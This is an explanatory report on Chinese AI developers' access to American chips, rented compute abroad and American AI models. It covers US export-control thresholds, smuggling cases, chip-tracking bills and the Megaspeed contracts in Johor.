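# Chinese AI developers' access to American chips, cloud computing and AI models

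## What Chinese AI developers get from the United States, and who controls it

Chinese companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) buy chips that American firms design, rent computing power on such chips in other countries, and use American AI models over the internet. The US government restricts some of this by law, American companies restrict some of it by contract, and the Chinese government blocks part of it.

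Five developers come up most often. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with a reasoning model that anyone could download. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.AI, also in Beijing, came out of Tsinghua University under the name Zhipu and makes the GLM models. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, makes the Qwen models, sells cloud computing and designs AI chips. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Their resources differ considerably. Alibaba's capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the three months to September 2026, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. A company that size can build data centers at home and abroad, while a start-up mostly has to rent.

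### What it takes to build and run a model

Chinese AI developers are best known for large language models. A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training software sets the parameters by using the model to predict the next word in a stretch of text, measuring the error, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating this trillions of times.

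By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a real training run. At that rate, training would take about 475 years on one chip, or about five weeks on 5,000 chips with fast enough links between them. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed, though developers tend to use the freed computation to train a bigger model.

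Answering a question with a finished model takes far less work than training it, roughly two operations per parameter for each token, but the work continues for as long as people use the model. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80, so a single copy of the model needs three chips, and a service with millions of users runs many copies. Training a modern model also involves running it, because part of the training consists of letting the model attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A developer short of chips therefore has to choose between serving customers today and training the next model. All this processing work is usually called compute.

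A company that does not own chips can rent them from a cloud provider, which runs data centers and lets customers use the machines over a network. A neocloud is a cloud provider whose main business is renting out AI chips. The customer loads its own data and software, trains its own model and takes it away. An API (application programming interface) gives the customer much less. The customer's software sends questions to a model on the owner's servers and receives the answers, but the model's parameters stay on those servers. The owner of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own chips. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, so disputes over cutting off access concern the closed models.

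### Four channels

| Channel | Who can close it | Kind of bar |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS); the chip seller; the Chinese state, at its own border | US law; commercial choice; Chinese policy |
| Compute rented abroad | The data center; BIS, directly since November 2026 | Contract or commercial choice; US law |
| American models used through an API or app | The AI company; the Chinese state | Contract, backed by technical blocks; Chinese internet controls |
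| Network connections | The US telecom regulator; the carriers; the Chinese state | US law; commercial choice; Chinese internet controls |

Companies do not always sell what the law allows. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny applications to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China and began judging them case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 is a powerful chip, though not Nvidia's best. The administration approved some sales, but by November, Chan reports, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China. BIS also does not act alone within the government. Its press release on the November 2026 rule about rented compute, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing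 the text.

American AI companies restrict access to their models by contract. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supports its API only in the places on its list of *Supported Countries and Territories*, which does not include China. This rule went mostly unenforced until OpenAI announced that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July 2024, as reported in Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further the next year. Its notice *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any company more than half owned by firms from places such as China, wherever that company operates. The Decoder reported that the change could affect companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the owner of WeChat. Beijing also restricts access to American models. It had long blocked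 the ChatGPT app, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes the API as the back door that Chinese developers used until OpenAI shut it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, oversees network connections. Between 2019 and 2023 it denied or revoked the international operating authority of five companies controlled by foreign adversaries, according to the *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026). Carr's statement introduced a wider proposal that would, among other things, stop American carriers from exchanging traffic with such companies. It is unclear how much of the internet this would affect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026), notes that the proposal concentrates on traditional agreements between carriers and does not identify which commercial arrangements for exchanging traffic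 it would cover. China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, objected in a filing that called Chinese carriers the "primary gateways" for traffic between the two countries, according to Qi (2026), in *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

### How a US export control works

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which are based on a list of goods, software and technology. The list has one entry for AI chips and another for the computers built around them. Whether a chip falls under the chip entry depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. BIS first restricted these goods in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

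An item can fall under the regulations without needing a license, which is BIS's permission for a transaction. Whether a license is needed depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter is primarily responsible for obtaining the license before shipping. BIS also publishes a review policy for each kind of case, so applicants know what to expect. An application will almost certainly fail under a "presumption of denial" but has a chance under case-by-case review.

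US export controls also apply outside the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything inside the country and every item of US origin wherever it now is, so a resale from Malaysia to China can need a license just as the first shipment did. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts or software, which for most destinations is 25 percent of the value. A third route, the foreign direct product rule, matters most for AI chips, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but the manufacturer TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Under this rule, an advanced chip made abroad falls under the regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. For advanced computing chips, this applies whatever the destination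 country. A reseller in a third country can therefore break US law with a sale that is legal there.

BIS's country groups determine which destinations face the strictest treatment. Country Group D:5, in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* of the regulations, consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China here. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately.

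Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does, even if the company operates somewhere else. Without this headquarters test, a Beijing company could easily avoid the license requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. In January 2025 BIS moved the test, for the most powerful chips, into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce that scheme, which left exporters unsure whether the test still applied. BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that the test had applied all along. The test depends only on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so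 it does not cover a Singapore company that has Chinese customers but no Chinese parent.

All of these rules covered the movement of items. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This left Chinese companies free to rent chips that they could not buy. BIS took a similar view of software, saying that a foreigner who uses it on an American server, without downloading it or receiving any code, has not received an export. This helps explain why American companies' own terms have governed access to their models.

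### One laboratory, four channels

Suppose a lab in Beijing wants 2,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are far more powerful than any the United States allows into China. A distributor would need a license to sell them to the lab and has no real prospect of getting one. If the lab set up a subsidiary in Singapore to buy the chips, it would face the same obstacle under the headquarters test. The chips may still reach Beijing through a middleman who lies about where they are going. This is diversion, and the people who ship the chips break US law. Washington can try to stop the next shipment, but it has no easy way to recall chips the lab already has, and they will go on working for years.

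The lab could instead sign a contract with a neocloud in Malaysia that already owns B300s. The lab's engineers would upload their data, run the training from their desks in Beijing and copy the trained model's parameters home. Before 19 November 2026, the rental itself needed no license. Since then, anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a license if they know the data center will provide compute above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China. If the neocloud ends the service, the lab keeps the models it has trained there but can no longer use the neocloud's machines to train new ones.

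The lab's engineers also want to use Claude to write code and perhaps to train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic does not serve China, and its ownership rule also excludes the lab's Singapore subsidiary. So the lab pays for a relay, a server that forwards its questions and hides where they come from. This breaks a contract, and if Anthropic notices, it can close the account at once without asking any government, but the lab keeps the answers it has already collected.

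Everything the lab sends abroad travels over a carrier's lines. The lab itself holds no FCC license and would not be a party to any FCC case. A ban on exchanging traffic would bind American carriers, but it would also affect the lab and everyone else who uses the same links, including banks, airlines and families. The lab's connection to Malaysia need not pass through the United States.

### Turning points, October 2022 to November 2026

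- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- 17 November 2023: The headquarters test takes effect.
- 9 July 2024: OpenAI begins to block API traffic from China.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covers the parameters of certain closed models.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 4 September 2025: Anthropic extends its ban to companies under majority Chinese ownership.
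- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends for a year its September rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, according to the Federal Register (2025).
- January 2026: BIS opens H200-class chips to case-by-case review for China.
- 30 April 2026: The FCC proposes limits on traffic exchange with Chinese carriers.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies.
- 19 November 2026: The rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
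- 19 November 2026: The FCC bars three Chinese carriers from direct access to US phone numbers, as reported by Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*.

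## Buying chips: what US law allows and what counts as smuggling

US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed repeatedly since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed just within the limits.

### How the law measures a chip

The chip entry on the US control list relies on two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

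TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

AI software can use long, precise numbers or short, less precise ones, which chips generally process faster. Multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers makes speeds at different lengths comparable. Under the legal definition (Federal Register, 2025), a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. If a chip can handle several lengths, the highest result is used, excluding any extra speed the chip gains by skipping zeros.

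Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. Without this second measure, a designer could cut an H100 into quarters and sell each as a separate chip with a TPP of about 3,950, and a buyer could then wire four of them together. Each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, so the control would cover it.

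The entry covers a chip for data centers if it meets any of these tests:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The entry does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as gaming graphics cards.

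### Why Nvidia built the H20

The October 2022 rules instead covered chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, BIS concluded that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and adopted the present thresholds, which the H800 exceeded.

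The 2023 rule also set a presumption of denial for sales to China and extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve a sale unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. Companies had asked for more time to adapt to such changes, but BIS replied that delaying the 2022 rules by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components.

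Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a speed of 296 trillion operations a second and a density of 2.9, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). That speed is for 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. The chip's density was above 1.6, so its TPP had to stay below 2,400, which it did by 32 points. Its TPP was above 1,600, so its density also had to stay below 3.2. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

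Neither measure takes account of memory, and the H20 has plenty, with 96 gigabytes that it can read at up to 4,000 gigabytes a second. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and with few users at a time this takes longer than the arithmetic. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, needs 21 milliseconds to read them once, while an H20 needs 17.5.

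This made the H20 a poor chip for training a model from scratch but a good one for serving customers. It also explains why two comparisons with the H100 seem to contradict each other. SemiAnalysis found the H20 over 20 percent faster at running language models, while Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, puts it at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower in AI work. The 6.69 figure is almost exactly the ratio between the two chips' TPPs, so it describes work limited by arithmetic, as much of training is.

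The H20 was also useful for the part of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made this argument and urged BIS to block H20 shipments at once and rewrite the controls to cover chips built for running models.

### The stop and restart of 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia in a letter that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. The government left the published thresholds unchanged, but the letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, which closed the gap in the two measures. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

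The administration reversed course within three months. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured it of licenses, and in August President Trump said the company would give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Few sales followed, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying.

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The H200 has the same arithmetic power as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's, and faster memory than either. The official reason, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), was that the sales would "strengthen national security".

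### What the law allows in December 2026

The January 2026 rule that carried out Trump's decision added a limit on memory speed. BIS reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, falls just below both limits.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Policy on a sale from the United States to China |
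|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | License required by the letter of April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B300 | above 35,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

An applicant who wants case-by-case review must certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. It must also certify that the total computing power of that chip model sent to China will not exceed half of what US customers have received. The buyer may not be a military user or give one remote access, and it must explain how it checks its own customers. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must give BIS a list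 of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment in the United States. TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan, but case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will deny direct shipments from Taiwan to China. The chips therefore go first to the United States, where the US government takes a share of the sale through a 25 percent tariff, and then to China.

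The rule does not help a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center outside China. BIS also applies a presumption of denial to those applications, so ByteDance has a better chance of a license for H200s in Beijing than in Singapore.

### How many chips have arrived

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips began slowly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. Each licensed company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks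 the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

Washington had approved ten buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips. According to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping them.

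The $2.4 billion sales figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong. At an assumed price of $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 90,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have booked the sale of most of the stored chips, or the estimate may be too high. The number in use on the mainland is easier to judge. If "several" companies means between three and ten, the licensed route has supplied between 30,000 and 100,000 chips.

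Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only in general terms, saying "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### What counts as diversion

Diversion means moving controlled chips to a buyer or country they were not licensed for. Smuggling is deliberate diversion. Much of what people call smuggling does not fit this definition, and following one set of chips makes the differences easier to see.

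Suppose a distributor in Malaysia resells 100 servers with B300 chips to a Malaysian bank. Until November 2026, the sale needed no US license, provided the bank had no Chinese parent. It generally needs one now, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips require a license. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the five as posing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

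If the distributor instead sells the servers without a license to a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary, the sale counts as diversion under the headquarters test, even if the servers never leave Malaysia.

The distributor could also keep the servers and rent them to engineers in Beijing. Because the chips and their owner stay where they are, this is remote access, which has a separate rule. When BIS confirmed the headquarters test in May 2026, it added that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

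Flying servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a US license is clearly diversion, but it may still be legal under Malaysian law. When Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, came under suspicion, Malaysia began to examine whether anyone had re-exported chips in ways Malaysian law permits. Singapore investigated possible false declarations about where servers were going, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

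A seller can often spot a suspicious order. BIS wrote a vetting form for the chip industry that helps sellers check whether an order is too large for a company of that size, whether the customer is paying more than the market price, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination, and whether payment comes from a country with no other part in the deal. A smuggler with a convincing front company can pass most of these checks, and the seller may never learn where the chips went.

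### Cases in court

In the largest recent case, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China. No court has yet tested the allegations. The $2.5 billion figure appears in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report. An eight-chip AI server costs perhaps $300,000 to $500,000, so the sum would have bought 40,000 to 67,000 chips if all of it went on such servers.

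A second prosecution, for moving H100 and H200 chips to China, became public on 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200s there. The case involved $160 million of chips, according to *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, an article from Introl, a data center contractor. At around $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty, so this case, unlike the larger one, rests partly on admissions.

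Some cases are much smaller. In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people who had allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through other countries. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Court cases give only a minimum, since they cover just the schemes that investigators found. The best-known estimate of the total comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Using public evidence, it estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little of the trade outsiders can observe.

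In July 2025, the *Financial Times* found from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that Chinese sellers had supplied at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips, much of it newer hardware, in the three months after the US stopped H20 sales to China. At an assumed black-market price of $60,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 chips, or nearly 70,000 a year if sales continued at that pace.

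The two estimates differ partly because the think tank tried to cover all smuggling in a year, including unreported smuggling, while the newspaper added up only the transactions it had evidence for, which gives a minimum. They also cover different years and different chips, and one B200 has the computing power of several A100s. Customs statistics do little to narrow the range because they group AI servers with other computers. The total would also be higher if the definition of smuggling included chips that Chinese subsidiaries hold in Southeast Asia without a license, even though those chips are not in China.

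Even so, the evidence shows that the lowest figures are too low for the whole period since 2022. If the allegations in the $2.5 billion case are true, a single group moved several times the think tank's lower bound for 2024. If the middle estimate is right, smuggling also brought in more chips in one year than the licensed H200 trade had delivered to the mainland by November 2026.

### Proposals to track chips

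Under current law, a seller checks the customer before the sale and has little way of knowing where the chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export, but it does not specify a method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and location signals from the chips themselves as possible methods.

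A trusted server in a known place could check a chip's location without GPS, which works badly inside a data center. The server sends the chip a challenge and times how long the chip takes to reply with a code that only it can produce. Data in a fiber-optic cable travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the challenge has come from no more than 200 kilometers away. A server in Singapore would wait at least about 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. The owner could also disconnect the chip, so the method works only if somebody follows up when a chip stops responding.

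The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, answered in November that Nvidia's own staff had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The industry's objection applies mainly to location signals. The Commerce Department could instead choose inspections and written statements, which are ordinary practice.

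Opponents also fear that tracking would cost American companies export sales. Three security firms argued the opposite in a letter to congressional leaders. According to Sputnik's summary, they said better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. The firms develop location technology and would profit from the law, as their letter acknowledged.

Rehman (2026), by contrast, criticizes the bill as too weak in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise. Rehman points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic" inspections and does not require surprise ones, so an owner who knows the date can prepare. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips when they are exported or transferred, so it would not affect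 those already in China.

The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills that senators have considered adding to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress almost always passes. Other Senate proposals would let Congress review licenses for AI chip sales to China and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, for the first time backed a group of bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support matters because committee members want the measures in the defense bill, but Congress had not yet enacted any of them.

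## Renting computing power outside China

When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, only its data, its software and the finished model cross the border, whereas licensed exporters and smugglers have to get the chips themselves into China. Until November 2026, most of these rentals needed no US license.

### From a chip order to a training run

An offshore arrangement usually involves four companies besides the Chinese customer. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which builds them into servers of eight chips or, for some of the newest models, into tall racks that link 72. A neocloud buys the machines. It often has no building of its own, so it leases space, electricity and cooling from a data center operator. The neocloud's staff install the machines, replace broken parts and keep the network running. The Chinese company, or its subsidiary in Singapore, signs a contract with the neocloud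 for a set amount of computing power, sometimes for several years and with a large deposit.

The neocloud then gives the customer's engineers accounts on the machines, and they upload their training data. Ten trillion tokens of text fill about 40 terabytes, which takes nine hours to upload over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Video takes up far more space, and a petabyte would take more than nine days to upload over the same connection, so flying it in on hard drives can be quicker.

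To start training, an engineer in Hangzhou or Beijing submits a short file that names the program to run, the data to use and the number of chips. Software in the data center reserves the chips and starts the program on all of them. Every few hours the program saves a copy of the model's parameters, so if a chip breaks, the customer loses hours of work rather than weeks. The engineer monitors the model's error rate from China and can stop or restart the run remotely. The finished parameters are small compared with the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which reach China in under three minutes.

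The neocloud can measure how heavily its chips are used, but it does not normally look at what a customer runs on them. It may therefore know who signed the contract, but not which model the customer is training or whether somebody else is using the account.

Renting also spares the customer a large purchase. Renting a B300 for an hour cost $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to a price index cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). At that price, renting 2,000 of the chips would cost about $11 million a month. A company that could get a license to buy them would pay around $100 million.

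### Who owns the machines

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Who runs the machines | Typical contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud | A neocloud with no Chinese parent | The neocloud | Rental of some of its chips, for hours or years |
| Chinese company's overseas cloud | The Chinese company, or a firm that leases chips to it | The Chinese company | Rental to its own engineers and to outside customers |
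| Data center for one Chinese customer | A neocloud or local company | The neocloud, to the customer's requirements | Several years, for all or most of the site, with a deposit |

Some Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, have their own clouds abroad. In 2026 Alibaba opened two data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, which gave it its largest infrastructure presence in Southeast Asia, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). Alibaba still needs a license to put Nvidia's best chips in them, because the headquarters test also applies to its Malaysian subsidiary. Without a license, a Chinese-owned cloud abroad must use older or weaker chips, Chinese-made chips, or machines that belong to someone else.

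The test does not cover a neocloud with no Chinese parent, so Chinese companies have a reason to let one build a site for them. But if the Chinese customer pays for the machines in advance and uses all of them for most of their working lives, the rental is close to a purchase. The 2023 US rules were also meant to curb shipments of chips acquired on a Chinese company's behalf, so the contract's details can matter a great deal.

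### Why Southeast Asia

Singapore has many undersea cables, a large financial center and courts that foreign investors trust, but little spare land or electricity. Its government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 under tight limits. Much of the demand moved to Johor, Malaysia, where land and power are cheaper and the network delay to Singapore is about a millisecond. The Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride from Singapore, has similar advantages.

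Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). That is roughly $30 billion at four ringgit to the dollar, though not all of it served Chinese demand. The boom has also burdened people living nearby. A data center complex in Johor drew the country's first protests of their kind, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar, 2026).

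The business could be very profitable for the neoclouds. In 2025, an Nvidia Blackwell chip, such as the B200 or B300, cost around $50,000 including its share of the rack. Rented out continuously at $7.72 an hour, it would bring in about $67,000 a year. Customers with long contracts usually pay less, and the neocloud has to pay for the building and electricity, but it could still recover the price of the chip fairly quickly.

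American investors and suppliers profited too. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* analysis that found Wall Street banks, hedge funds and state pension funds had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese ties that build, supply or run data centers in the region. Nvidia gained a large market, then began to restrict it. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the company reportedly told foreign cloud companies in early November 2026 to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

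### Alibaba's chips in Johor

The best-documented case involves Alibaba and Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud that US officials suspect of diverting chips. In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL (repeated in Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). YTL Power denied helping China obtain the chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). The *Times* had also tied Alibaba to a laboratory with military links. Alibaba called the report "groundless" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, 2026).

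Two weeks later Reuters published details from 110 internal contract approvals, worth $13.3 billion in total, that Megaspeed recorded in 2024 and 2025. The details appear in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, and in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a companion list of the largest deals. The total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it greatly overstates what Megaspeed spent on chips.

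The individual orders are more useful. The H100 and H200 servers cost about $244,000 each, a plausible price for a server with eight chips. The GB300 "modules" cost $3.2 million each, which fits a rack of 72. On those assumptions, Speedmatrix's largest orders come to about 70,000 chips:

| Order | Price | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
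| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 818 H200 servers | about $199 million | 6,500 |
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | 17,900 |

At least two of these orders seem to have been for Alibaba. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had a $445 million agreement with Megaspeed for 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the H200 servers in one of Speedmatrix's orders. Apex also signed a $1.1 billion supplement for 44,820 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), due by 28 February 2026. A rack of 72 GB300s performs about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the supplement would take 249 racks, which matches the 249 GB300 modules that Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025. This is an inference from matching numbers, but two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

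Apex's deposits were unusually large. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both equal about $3.45 million per unit, close to the price of a whole rack. If the units are racks and the two entries do not overlap, Apex was reserving about 76,000 Blackwell chips and depositing roughly their full purchase price.

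Approvals like these are good evidence of what Megaspeed's managers agreed to, but weaker evidence of what happened next. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the machines, or whether anyone obtained the US licenses that some of them may have required. The records do not show any hardware reaching China.

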